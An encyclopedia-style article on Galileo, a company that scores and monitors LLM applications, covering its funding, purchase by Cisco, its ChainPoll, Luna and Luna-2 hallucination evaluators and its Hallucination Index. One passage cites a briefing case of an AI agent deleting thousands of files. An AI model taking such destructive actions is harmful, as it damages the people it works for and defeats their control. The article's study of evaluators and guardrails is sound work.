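# Galileo: its tools for evaluating and monitoring AI applications, and its Hallucination Index

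## The company, from its founding to its purchase by Cisco

Galileo Technologies is an American software company whose tools score and monitor the output of applications that run on large language models. A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text, and in these applications it writes the answers. Galileo sells mainly to engineering teams at large businesses, which provide chatbots and similar software to customers or staff and need to know how often the answers are wrong. Three former employees of Google and Uber founded the company in 2021. It published the Hallucination Index, a ranking of LLMs, in November 2023 and again in July 2024. Cisco, which makes network equipment, bought Galileo in 2026 and now sells its product as Splunk Agent Observability.

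### What the software does

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support chatbot whether he can return headphones he opened twenty days ago. The shop's returns page allows fourteen days for opened goods, but the chatbot tells him, fluently and politely, that he has thirty. The shop must now either honour the thirty-day limit the chatbot made up or explain to an annoyed customer that its website misled him.

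Engineers call such an error a hallucination, and Galileo scores two kinds separately. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, for example if the chatbot had added that the law gives every buyer a year to return headphones. A closed-domain hallucination is a claim, true or false, that the text supplied to the model does not support. That text usually comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software looks up documents, here the returns page, and gives them to the model with the customer's question. The page allows fourteen days but the chatbot said thirty, so its answer contains a closed-domain hallucination.

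An answer can have one kind of error without the other. Suppose the shop moved from fourteen days to thirty last month and nobody updated the page. A check against the page would pass the wrong answer, "fourteen days", because the page supports it, and fail the correct answer, "thirty days". Anyone who reads a Galileo score therefore has to know which kind of error it measures.

The score comes from an evaluator, which Galileo earlier called a metric. An evaluator is a prompt, model or piece of code that scores an output on one quality. Simple code is enough for some qualities. For example, a pattern search can find a credit-card number. Checking the refund rule requires reading both the page and the answer. A common choice for this is an LLM judge, a general-purpose LLM prompted to score another model's output, and every check then requires at least one more model call. Much of Galileo's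 research went into this step. Its ChainPoll method prompts a judge with the same question several times, and its Luna models are small models trained to do the judge's work faster and more cheaply.

The shop can tell from a low score that an answer was bad, but not why. The search may have fetched the shipping page by mistake, or it may have fetched the right page but the model didn't use it. To find out, an engineer opens the trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and retrieved documents behind one result. Recording what a running system does in enough detail to explain its failures is called observability, a term software engineers applied to servers and databases long before chatbots. But reading a trace the next morning doesn't help the man with the headphones. To help him, the shop would have needed a guardrail, an evaluator that runs in the live path and can block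 or change an output before it reaches a user or triggers an action.

The words "triggers an action" matter more as companies move from chatbots to agents, which are LLM applications that plan steps and call tools rather than only answering. An agent in place of the shop's chatbot could pay the promised refund. *Cisco brings Splunk AI on premises, expands agent observability, monitors token costs* (Dubie, 2026) describes a worse case from a Cisco press briefing, in which an agent deletes thousands of files and the IT department has to work out whether it malfunctioned or an attacker had compromised it.

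### Founders and first product

Vikram Chatterji, Yash Sheth and Atindriyo Sanyal all worked on machine learning before founding Galileo, as Pompliano (2023) describes in *Meet Yash Sheth, whose Galileo aims to improve A.I. modeling*. Chatterji worked at Google AI on models that extracted particular facts from scanned identity documents for financial firms. Sheth worked at Google on speech recognition in more than 100 languages and was a member of its Google Brain research group. Sanyal, who had also worked at Apple, worked on Uber's feature store, a shared collection of prepared data for thousands of the company's models. An early report, SiliconANGLE's *Galileo exits stealth mode with $5.1M in funding to optimize AI training* (2022), mistakenly swaps Sheth's and Sanyal's employers.

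Galileo was founded in 2021, but the month is uncertain. VentureBeat dated the founding to late 2021, while the founders' account from October 2024 put it three and a half years earlier, which suggests the spring. The company is unrelated to Galileo AI, a San Francisco start-up that made a tool for turning written descriptions into app and website designs (McKay, *Galileo AI Raises $4.4M*). Google bought that start-up in 2025 and turned it into a product named Stitch.

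All three founders had dealt with bad data. Chatterji told VentureBeat that his team could pick a model off the shelf, but that 80 to 90% of the work was finding and cleaning erroneous examples in the data. The pandemic made the problem worse. According to Pompliano, many models went out of date in 2020 because their training data predated the pandemic, and companies had to retrain them quickly.

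Galileo's first product was a tool for cleaning training data. The company came out of stealth in May 2022 with $5.1 million of seed money, in a round led by the investment firm The Factory. Its software searched collections of text for mislabelled examples, categories with too few examples, and data that no longer resembled the data the model would receive in use. One of its measures, the "data error potential score", estimated how likely errors were and how much they would harm the model. On 1 November 2022 the company announced a free edition and an $18 million Series A round led by Battery Ventures, which brought its total funding to $23.1 million. The announcement, which Galileo's investor Walden Catalyst reprinted as *New Investment* (2022), called Galileo "the first ML data intelligence company for unstructured data". ML is machine learning, and unstructured data means text, images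 and speech as opposed to tables.

The evidence for that first product was customer testimonials. An engineer at the software firm Enterpret credited Galileo with a ten-point rise in F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. That is a large gain if it holds generally, but testimonials in a press release are not enough to establish whether it does.

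### From training data to agents

Four weeks after the Series A, OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company that wanted software to read or write text could now pay to use a trained model and write instructions for it, without having to clean a training set of its own. But the model's answers varied and were sometimes invented. Galileo's customers began using these models, and Galileo changed its products to suit. The change was still under way in August 2023, when Pompliano described a suite of products for applying generative AI "and popular machine learning algorithms" to a company's data, while Sheth still talked mostly about retraining models. Three months later Galileo published the first Hallucination Index, which established its public identity as a company that measured hallucinations.

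By the autumn of 2024, hallucination was one of many qualities that Galileo scored, and the company called its broader business "Evaluation Intelligence". On 15 October it announced a $45 million Series B round led by Scale Venture Partners. *Announcing our Series B, Evaluation Intelligence Platform*, by the founders Chatterji, Sheth and Sanyal, put the total raised at $68 million, which matches the sum of the three rounds. *Investing in Galileo, the Leading Gen AI Testing and Monitoring Platform*, written by Carbonara, Rastogi and colleagues for Citi Ventures, one of the new investors, described the platform's four modules. Fine-Tune continued Galileo's earlier work on training data, Evaluate scored applications during development, Observe monitored them in production, and Protect intercepted harmful prompts and outputs. The Luna models underlay all four.

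Galileo built Luna to lower the cost of evaluation. In SiliconANGLE's *AI observability firm Galileo raises $45M to improve AI model accuracy* (2024), Chatterji said that using humans or LLMs to judge answers "is expensive, slow and does not scale". The same criticism applies to Galileo's own ChainPoll, which puts each question to an LLM judge several times. A company can afford this when it tests a chatbot on two hundred questions before launch, but probably not when it wants to check every live conversation. According to the founders, several of Galileo's customers ran dozens of evaluations on millions of queries a day.

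Chatterji and colleagues also wrote that they had worked on "AI's measurement problem" from the first day. This is loosely true, since a score for bad training examples is a measurement. But Galileo's 2022 product did not grade chatbot answers, so the company's experience with that task dates from about 2023.

The company's description last changed, to the reliability and observability of agents, as customers began to give LLMs tools to use. Around the spring of 2025, Galileo and Cisco both joined AGNTCY, a consortium that writes open specifications for agents. A year later, Cisco introduced Galileo to its customers as a company that monitors and restrains multi-agent systems. There was demand for such products. *Cisco To Acquire Galileo* (Ashley, 2026) cites a January 2026 survey of 393 decision-makers by Futurum, the analyst firm that employs Ashley. In the survey, 30.9% listed agent observability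 among their buying priorities, compared with 23.7% for distributed tracing, an established technique for following a request through ordinary software. Futurum also advises technology companies, so it may overstate demand.

### Customers and growth

The Series B announcement named Twilio, Comcast, HP and ServiceTitan as customers or partners, and claimed six of the fifty largest American companies as well. HP also built the product into its own AI development software, Z by HP AI Studio. Chatterji's later author page at Splunk, *Vikram Chatterji's Blog Posts*, claims "dozens of Fortune 500 organizations". These claims make it likely that large firms found the tools useful enough to pay for, but they don't show whether the tools' scores were right.

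Chatterji and colleagues reported that revenue had grown by 834% since the beginning of 2024. This is the best-known figure about the business, but it is harder to use because they did not give the starting level. Growth of 834% means that revenue reached 9.34 times that level. This would fit a small start-up that went from $200,000 a year to $1.9 million with a few new contracts, or an established supplier that went from $5 million to $47 million. The announcement also uses terms loosely. It applies the 834% to "revenue" in one place and to annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, in another. It gives a quadrupling in the number of enterprise customers, which is growth of 300%, and also "400% growth in new customers", which may or may not count the same thing.

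Carbonara and colleagues at Citi Ventures repeated the 834% figure, but their firm had just invested in Galileo and they added no other figures. Walden Catalyst, another investor, reported in *From Insight to Outcome* that recurring revenue grew by more than 300% in 2025. By these figures Galileo grew very fast, but its initial size remains unknown because neither figure came with a starting revenue.

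### The purchase by Cisco

Cisco announced on 9 April 2026 that it intended to buy Galileo. It did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Galileo to strengthen Splunk's agentic monitoring capabilities* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the investors got back more than their $68 million. Walden Catalyst, one of the investors, called the sale a successful outcome, but the reasons it gave were partly defensive. Well-funded start-ups had crowded into the field, and the large cloud companies had begun to include similar tools in broader packages. Walden Catalyst described the managers' choice to continue inside a larger company as "a pragmatic decision".

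Cisco had bought Splunk, a maker of software for searching and monitoring machine data, for $28 billion in March 2024. Early in 2026 Splunk introduced its own monitoring of AI agents, as Li (2026) described in *Splunk Observability Update (Q1 2026)*, and Cisco intended Galileo to strengthen this monitoring. The deal closed in May, and Lin, writing for Splunk in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, gave three reasons for it. Galileo brought a library of ready-made and customisable evaluators, guardrails that could intercept a prompt or output in under 200 milliseconds, and Luna-2 models that made it affordable to score live traffic continuously, without paying for a leading general-purpose LLM as judge. These are a seller's claims about its new purchase, but they show that Cisco thought it was buying chiefly speed and low cost.

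Most of Galileo's staff were to move to Cisco, and Chatterji is now a product leader there. The product's name was dropped. In June, Splunk's Hilts presented the successor as Splunk Agent Observability in *Splunk Observability at Cisco Live*, and Splunk now treats the two names as referring to the same product. Splunk released it on 7 August, according to that month's release notes, *August 2026* (2026), and customers had to ask support for access. Whiting (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways From Splunk .Conf26*, describes the August version as on-premises, meaning that customers run it on their own machines.

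At Splunk's conference in Denver in September, Cisco added a version of the product to Splunk's cloud service and another to Cisco Cloud Control, the platform from which customers manage Cisco's products together. It also added Tokenomics, which tracks spending on tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers usually bill. According to Gibson (2026), in *Cisco enhances Splunk to deliver trusted AI at scale*, Tokenomics covers a company's agents and its employees' use of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and forecasts the bill before the month ends. Another tool, Observability Studio, helps developers build monitoring into a new application from the start.

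These additions affect cost and convenience, but a change to the scoring itself was due in November. In a second *Splunk Observability at Cisco Live*, for the Melbourne edition of Cisco's conference, Hilts described a new family of evaluator models, Eval-G1, and a workspace called Evaluation Tuner, where staff who do not program can write checks in plain language. Hilts said Eval-G1 runs in about 100 milliseconds and is 95% accurate, but did not name the benchmark. If Eval-G1 replaces Luna-2, published measurements of Luna-2 will no longer describe what new customers run.

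Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE in April that existing customers would want to know about the roadmap and what would happen to pricing. Splunk has since answered part of this for new customers with a free edition that includes Agent Observability, has no time limit and covers up to 15 hosts (the machines being monitored). They can use it to try the evaluators on their own conversations before paying.

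### Rivals

Galileo is now part of Splunk, and its main rivals are the other large sellers of observability software. Ashley names Datadog and Dynatrace, which have both added LLM and agent monitoring to products that already monitor servers and applications. He thinks they compete on the depth of their monitoring, while Cisco competes on breadth because it can combine records of an agent's actions with network and security data. Cisco's other purchases fit this view. *Inside Cisco's AI Pivot* (Narcisi, 2026) lists Galileo alongside Astrix Security, which protects the identities that agents use to log in, and WideField Security, which Cisco intended to build into Splunk.

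Breadth is a good argument mainly for companies that already run on Cisco's equipment. A team that only wants to check whether its chatbot's answers match the returns page can use open-source evaluation libraries such as Ragas or DeepEval and display the results in Grafana's open-source dashboards. The team then has to integrate these tools itself and still has to test whether its chosen judge is reliable.

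More specifically, Ashley doubted whether Galileo's guardrails would still block bad outputs after the purchase or only add more alerts. In September Gibson still listed runtime guardrails that block inaccurate or unsafe actions, so the feature still exists. But a guardrail blocks whatever its evaluator scores badly. If the evaluator is wrong about the refund rule, the guardrail either lets the invented answer reach the customer or blocks a correct one.

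## How Galileo scores an answer for hallucination

Galileo published ChainPoll, its first method for scoring hallucinations, in October 2023, shortly before using it to rank models in the first Hallucination Index. Luna followed in June 2024, and Luna-2 later replaced it. ChainPoll still matters because it uses an LLM judge, as do most of Splunk's ready-made evaluators.

### ChainPoll

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, had an LLM judge examine the same answer several times and counted its verdicts. The method has four steps:

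1. The software sends the judge the question, the answer and any retrieved documents. A detailed prompt tells the judge to reason step by step before it decides whether the answer contains a hallucination.
2. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with yes or no.
3. The software repeats the request, usually until it has five verdicts. These can differ because an LLM chooses its words partly at random.
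4. The software divides the number of yes verdicts by the total.

Suppose the shop's chatbot now tells the man with the headphones, correctly, that he is too late to return them. The returns page allows fourteen days but doesn't contain the words "too late". In four of five runs, the judge compares twenty days with fourteen and finds that the page supports the answer. In the fifth, it returns "hallucinated" because the page doesn't mention this customer's case. The ChainPoll score is 1/5 = 0.2. Galileo's Context Adherence score is reversed, with 1 for an answer that the supplied text fully supports, so the engineer sees 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

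Galileo describes the score in its documentation as a leaning towards yes or no combined with a degree of certainty, and warns that a low score on a single example doesn't necessarily mean the answer is poor. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the page supports 80% of the answer, or that the answer has an 80% chance of being sound. Friel and Sanyal assume only that a higher ChainPoll score means a hallucination is more likely.

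Galileo says it repeats the question because all valid arguments lead to the right answer, while invalid ones can lead anywhere. This reasoning is more convincing for a sum, which has countless wrong answers, than for a yes-or-no question, which has only one. Repetition helps correct random errors, but it makes a consistent misreading look more certain. If the judge is right about an answer in 70% of its runs, and the runs are independent, the majority of five will be right 84% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of its runs, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

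Galileo uses the same method to produce two scores, changing only the prompt. With the Context Adherence prompt, the judge looks for closed-domain hallucinations, so it compares the answer with the documents. With the Correctness prompt, it looks for open-domain hallucinations and has to rely on what it learned in training. If the chatbot misstates the law on returns and the judge's training data contained the same mistake, the judge will probably pass the answer.

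ChainPoll also judges the answer as a whole. Ragas, the open-source library, instead has an LLM split the answer into statements and checks each one against the documents. In an example from Galileo's documentation, a user asked which risk factors for infection a particular study had found, and the model listed three. The documents mentioned all three, but not as findings of that study. Ragas gave the answer a perfect 1.0 because each statement looked true on its own, while Context Adherence gave it 0. Splitting answers does have this weakness, though Galileo chose the example.

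### AUROC and F1

Galileo's published tests mostly report one of two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates bad answers from good ones. Take one hallucinated answer and one sound answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the hallucinated one has the higher hallucination score, with a tie counted as half:

AUROC = P(s_bad > s_good) + ½ P(s_bad = s_good)

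Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no cut-off between passing and failing, but a guardrail needs one before it can block anything.

F1 applies once there is a cut-off. It combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really are bad, with recall, the share of bad answers that the evaluator flags:

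F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 100 answers contain hallucinations, and an evaluator flags 25 answers, 15 of them correctly. For detecting hallucinations, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. The evaluator passes the other 75 answers, which include 70 of the 80 supported ones. For identifying supported answers, its precision is therefore 0.93, its recall is 0.88 and its F1 is 0.90. Both F1 scores reflect the same mistakes, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows which answers it counts and how common they are.

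### The RealHall test

Friel and Sanyal tested ChainPoll on RealHall, a collection of four datasets that they assembled because they found earlier benchmarks too easy or too artificial. Two of the datasets test for closed-domain hallucinations. COVID-QA contains questions about Covid-19, and the researchers supplied four retrieved passages with each question. DROP contains questions that require reasoning over a passage, such as subtracting one number from another. The other two datasets test for open-domain hallucinations. One contains opening requests from Open Assistant, a set of conversations collected to train a chatbot, and the other contains quiz questions from TriviaQA. GPT-3.5-turbo, then OpenAI's standard inexpensive model, wrote most of the answers and was also ChainPoll's judge.

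Human annotators supplied only some of the labels, working on the earliest Open Assistant experiments. GPT-4 alone labelled COVID-QA and TriviaQA. For DROP, a rule compared the words of each answer with those of a reference answer and marked it as hallucinated only if the overlap score was zero. Friel and Sanyal justified using GPT-4 by reporting that it disagreed with their annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with one another, but they gave no figure.

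ChainPoll's average AUROC was 0.781. The next best method, SelfCheck-BertScore, reached 0.673. SelfCheck-BertScore has the model answer the same question another twenty times and checks whether those answers agree with the original, which requires about four times as much work from the LLM as ChainPoll does. The "11%" lead that the paper claims for ChainPoll is the absolute difference in AUROC, 0.108. Given one bad and one good answer chosen at random, ChainPoll ranked them correctly about 78 times in 100, and SelfCheck-BertScore about 67 times.

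Friel and Sanyal ran an ablation, a test with one part of the method removed. They kept the polling but replaced their detailed prompt with an ordinary request to reason step by step. The four scores they report for this version average 0.673, the same as SelfCheck-BertScore, so the wording of the prompt accounted for the whole average lead. On DROP, the score fell from 0.794 to 0.537, close to guessing. The paper doesn't print the detailed prompt, so an outsider could not rebuild the 2023 method exactly.

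### Luna

Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) replaced the LLM judge with Luna, a much smaller model with 440 million parameters. Luna is an encoder, which means it reads text and assigns numbers to the tokens but doesn't write any text. For each token of the chatbot's answer, Luna estimates the probability that the supplied documents support that token. It handles only closed-domain hallucinations, because a model this small doesn't know enough about the world to check an answer without documents.

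Long documents posed a problem, since an encoder becomes slow as its input grows. Luna therefore divides the documents into windows and reads each window together with the whole question and the whole answer. If p_j^i is the support for token j in window i, the scores combine as follows:

- p_j = max over windows i of p_j^i
- P_S = min over tokens j of p_j
- P_H = 1 − P_S

Taking the maximum across windows means a token needs support in only one of them. Taking the minimum across tokens means the answer is only as well supported as its least supported token. P_H is the resulting probability of hallucination.

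Suppose the shop's chatbot answers that customers can return opened goods within fourteen days and that the refund goes to the original card. The time limit is near the top of a long returns page and the payment rule is near the bottom, so they fall into different windows. For simplicity, all the tokens in a claim have the same score in this example.

| Claim | Support in window 1 | Support in window 2 | Maximum |
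|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen days | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Refund to the card | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The smaller of the two maxima is 0.90, so P_H = 0.10 and the answer passes. A model that scored each window alone would have given hallucination probabilities of 0.92 for the first and 0.90 for the second, and flagged the correct answer both times.

The formulas also suggest that Luna could fail when a claim depends on two passages, such as one that gives a return period and another that extends it for Christmas purchases. If the passages fall into different windows, neither window fully supports the claim, and taking the maximum across windows does not combine their evidence. This could happen fairly often, because the deployed version used windows of only 512 tokens, and the question and answer took up part of each.

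Luna's main advantage was its price. For ten queries a second of 4,000 tokens each, Belyi and colleagues estimated a monthly cost of $1,750 for Luna and $75,168 for ChainPoll with three verdicts per answer. Most of ChainPoll's cost came from using an LLM at all, since a single GPT-3.5 verdict per answer would have cost $59,616. The two extra verdicts added fairly little because OpenAI charged for the long prompt only once per batch. Luna was also faster, taking 0.23 seconds per query compared with 3.0 for ChainPoll.

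### Two tests of Luna, with different labels

Belyi and colleagues first tested Luna on questions from customer support, finance, medicine, law and general knowledge. Luna's AUROC was 0.80, against 0.74 for ChainPoll and 0.66 for a single plain prompt to GPT-3.5. But GPT-4-turbo had labelled all the answers, so the test measured agreement with GPT-4-turbo. The paper's results table gives GPT-4-turbo a perfect 1.0 in every field because it was compared with its own labels.

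Luna had a further advantage here, because its training labels also came from GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo tended to reject some kind of sound answer, Luna could learn to do the same, which would raise its score. As a precaution, Belyi and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo reason before labelling, compared its verdict on each whole answer with its verdicts on the sentences, and sent conflicting cases back up to three times. This removes contradictions but not errors that the model makes consistently. They acknowledged that noise and bias could remain and pointed to a second test, RAGTruth, as an outside check.

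RAGTruth contains 18,000 answers labelled by human experts. It covers question answering, news summaries, and data-to-text writing, which turns structured records into prose. Belyi and colleagues reported the F1 scores in the table, which are for hallucinated answers and are multiplied by 100. TruLens is another evaluation tool that uses an LLM judge.

| Method | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | Overall |
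|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll with GPT-3.5 | 40.5 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| Ragas | 35.7 | 61.9 | 40.8 | 52.0 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 prompt | 30.8 | 77.4 | 37.1 | 52.9 |
| TruLens | 36.6 | 79.0 | 44.5 | 60.4 |
| Luna | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2, 13B | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |

ChainPoll came last of these six overall, behind a single plain prompt to the same model and behind Ragas, the tool whose method Galileo criticises. The researchers had even chosen ChainPoll's cut-off to maximise its overall F1. It beat the plain prompt on summaries and on question answering, which is the task closest to what a support chatbot does. It lost on data-to-text because it caught only 35% of the hallucinated answers, while the plain prompt caught 96%.

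The plain prompt caught more hallucinations but also raised more false alarms. Across all three tasks, it caught 92% of the hallucinations, but only 37% of the answers it flagged contained one. ChainPoll caught 41%, and 55% of its flags were right. A company that especially wanted to avoid blocking good answers might still have preferred ChainPoll, but it would have missed more than half of the hallucinations.

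Luna did better, on two kinds of writing it had never trained on. The fine-tuned Llama-2 model clearly beat Luna, but that model is about thirty times larger and had trained on part of RAGTruth. RAGTruth also gives a reason to distrust the first test. With a plain prompt, GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the hallucinations, but human experts had found nothing wrong with more than half of the answers it flagged. Luna's labels came from a more careful procedure that was probably more accurate, but the paper doesn't measure by how much.

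GPT-3.5 is long out of date as a judge, and so is the first Luna as a product. But these results are still the most informative published comparison of Galileo's methods with others on labels that Galileo did not produce.

### Luna-2

Goel, Dsouza and colleagues (2026), in *Luna-2*, went back to the kind of model that writes text, but a small one, with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and the documents, and asks whether the documents fully support the answer. The model may reply with only one token, "true" or "false". Before an LLM produces a token, it assigns a raw score, s, to every possible one. Luna-2 keeps the two that matter and converts them into a probability:

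P(true) = exp(s_true) / (exp(s_true) + exp(s_false))

If "true" has a raw score of 2 and "false" has 1, the result is 0.73. Scoring takes one pass through the model, and the same input gives the same score. Each quality that Luna-2 checks, such as hallucination or toxicity, has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights about 3% the size of the shared model, so hundreds of evaluators can share one graphics processor. Luna-2 is fast, but it doesn't write out any reasoning, so an engineer who wants to know why an answer scored badly has to find out some other way.

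Bronsdon's launch post, *Introducing Luna-2*, gave an accuracy of 0.88, a response time of 152 milliseconds and a price of $0.02 per million tokens. It did not name the test behind the accuracy figure, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The paper reports an F1 of 0.95 for Context Adherence, almost level with the 0.96 of ChainPoll using GPT-4.1 as judge and far above the 0.43 of the same small model without the special training. Its test comes from RAGBench, a public dataset that Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) compiled at Galileo.

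That 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because about 4,400 of the test's answers are supported and only 600 are unsupported. Goel and colleagues don't state which group their F1 is calculated for, but "true" in their prompt means supported. If it is calculated for the supported answers, a program that always replied "true" would have a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.94. Three of the seven base models they tried scored almost exactly that, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, and may have caught hardly any hallucinations. The main version had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96. If those scores are also for the supported answers, it wrongly passed about 320 of the 600 unsupported answers as supported.

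Outsiders can download RAGBench and test other evaluators on it, but Luna-2 was available only to Galileo's enterprise customers, according to Bronsdon's post. A customer could settle the question by running Luna-2 on the 600 unsupported answers and counting how many it flags.

The speed claims hold for short inputs. Goel and colleagues found that Luna-2 took about 150 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 processor to check around 1,250 tokens, against 3 seconds for GPT-4.1. The smaller Luna-2 took 1.2 seconds at 15,000 tokens and 20 seconds at 100,000, so a guardrail that reads a whole contract would keep the user waiting. Luna-2 is also much cheaper. They put the cost of 1,000 checks at one or two cents with Luna-2, but give the cost with GPT-4.1 as $2.00 in one place and $3.60 in another.

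The current documentation includes a better test of LLM judges. On its *Context Adherence* page, Splunk reports results on 1,000 human-labeled answers, half of them supported. Always replying "true" would give an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4.1 reached 0.90, catching 446 of the 500 unsupported answers and wrongly failing 51 of the 500 supported ones. Three verdicts from the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini also gave 0.90, which fits ChainPoll's original idea, though Splunk gives no result for a single verdict from that model. The dataset is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat this test either, and the page has no result for Luna-2 on it.

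### Eval-G1

Splunk's newer Eval-G1 has the same basic design as Luna-2, with one small shared model, an adapter for each evaluator and a single-token verdict. Published figures for its speed disagree. Hilts called the 100-millisecond response time 2.5 times faster than that of traditional LLM judges, which would put those judges at about a quarter of a second. Splunk's product page, *Eval-G1 evaluation models*, gives about a third of a second for Eval-G1 and 2 to 5 seconds for an LLM judge, and claims a speed-up of up to 14 times. The two sources may describe different hardware or input lengths, but neither specifies them.

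The accuracy claims are no clearer. Hilts's 95% was "benchmark accuracy", while the product page promises a different measure, an F1 of up to 0.95, for evaluators that customers have tuned on their own examples. The product page names no test set either. It also claims that the evaluators cost up to 98% less than a leading LLM judge, but gives no price in dollars. Outsiders can't check any of this without access to the model. An evaluator that always gives identical inputs identical scores, which Splunk argues is what makes it trustworthy, will also repeat its mistakes, such as misreading the returns page.

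It is unclear whether Eval-G1 has shipped. The product page presents it as available and lets customers request a demonstration, but Splunk has not clearly confirmed that the general release planned for November happened. Its documentation for Context Adherence still lists Luna-2 as the small model, which customers have to contact the company to use.

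## How to read the Hallucination Index

For the Hallucination Index, Galileo asked many LLMs the same questions, scored the answers mostly with ChainPoll, and ranked the models by average score. The November 2023 and July 2024 editions used different tasks, so their scores cannot be compared with each other.

### November 2023: eleven models, three tasks

Galileo sorted seven public datasets into three tasks. For questions without RAG, the models answered from memory, using questions from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For questions with RAG, Galileo supplied each question with a passage from DROP or one of three similar datasets. For long-form text, the models responded to requests from Open Assistant. Galileo scored the RAG answers for Context Adherence and the other responses for Correctness.

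GPT-4 came first in all three tasks. VentureBeat reported these scores, among others:

| Model | Questions without RAG | Questions with RAG | Long-form text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (November 2023 version) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| MPT, 7B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 led Llama 2 by 0.12 when the models answered from memory, by 0.08 when they were given documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and by only 0.01 on long-form text. A company that already planned to supply documents had less reason to pay for GPT-4. In *Introducing the Hallucination Index*, Sheth, Sanyal and Chatterji suggested GPT-3.5-turbo as the cheaper choice for RAG and said they didn't expect anyone to treat the results "as gospel".

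The comparison may have slightly favoured OpenAI's models. Galileo ran the open models with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision but can reduce accuracy. It couldn't do this with GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, because OpenAI doesn't release their weights.

Correctness had its own weakness, as an example from Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index* shows. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", GPT-4 answered "Mozart" and received a score of 0.99. The tune is an old French melody on which Mozart wrote variations. The judge evidently made the same mistake, so it rewarded an error that TruthfulQA is meant to catch.

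### July 2024: 22 models, RAG only

For the second edition, Galileo dropped the tasks without documents. SiliconANGLE's *Midrange and open-source large language models earn top marks* (2024) reports that each prompt in the new test contained a question and a text with the answer in it, and that GPT-4o judged the response. Galileo ran the test at three lengths. Short texts had fewer than 5,000 tokens (a few pages), medium texts had 5,000 to 25,000 (about a chapter), and long texts had 40,000 to 100,000 (about a book).

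| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 0.95 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Galileo named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best model overall, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the best for its cost and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct the best open-source model. These titles depended partly on Galileo's judgment. In the full report, Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index* (2024), seven closed models tied at 1.00 on medium texts, and Galileo gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the title for that length because it was cheap. It named Cohere's Command R+ the "worst closed-source model" on short texts because it cost as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its score of 0.86 was higher than the 0.84 of GPT-3.5-turbo and an older Gemini. The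 scores are therefore a better guide than the titles to how well a model did.

The top score with documents rose from 0.76 in 2023 to 0.97 on short texts in 2024, but this overstates how much the models improved. GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 0.74 to 0.84 with only a minor version update, so much of its gain probably came from the new questions and the new judge.

### One test item, from document to rank

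For the medium and long texts, Galileo used a "needle" test, which measures whether a model can find one passage in a large amount of similar text. Galileo's *Methodology* explains how it built the prompts, and the *Hallucination Index* shows some of the answers.

One item came from Nvidia's annual report for its 2024 fiscal year. Galileo cut the report into passages and chose as the needle one that contained the sentence "In fiscal year 2024, our overall turnover rate was 2.7%." The question asked roughly what percentage of employees had left the company that year. Galileo surrounded the needle with other passages from the same kind of document until the text reached the required length, and moved the needle through twenty positions. In a text of 10,000 tokens, for example, it was placed at token 0, 500, 1,000, and so on to 9,500.

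In the long-context test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 2.7% and Mistral Large answered 5.3%. The judge only had to check whether the response contained the right answer, so Claude passed and Mistral failed. Nvidia's report for the previous year, reproduced in a Hugging Face dataset, puts employee turnover in fiscal 2023 at 5.3%. Mistral Large had probably learned this old figure in training and repeated it, even though the new one was in its prompt. A support chatbot would make the same kind of mistake if it gave a customer last year's returns policy when the current one was in its prompt.

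Each miss lowers a model's score at that length by 1/20, or 0.05. The long-context score is the average over four lengths, so one miss lowers it by 0.0125. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every test and scored 1.00, tying with three other models. It ranked above them because it did better on short texts. Claude 3 Haiku had trouble above 60,000 tokens and finished last on long context with 0.70.

Another model answered the Nvidia question by saying that the documents did not provide the information. It invented no figure, but it also failed, because its response did not include 2.7%. The medium and long scores therefore measure whether a model finds a fact, and they count a missed fact the same as an invented one. Only the short-text scores come from ChainPoll's usual check that the documents support the answer.

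### Is the gap between two models real?

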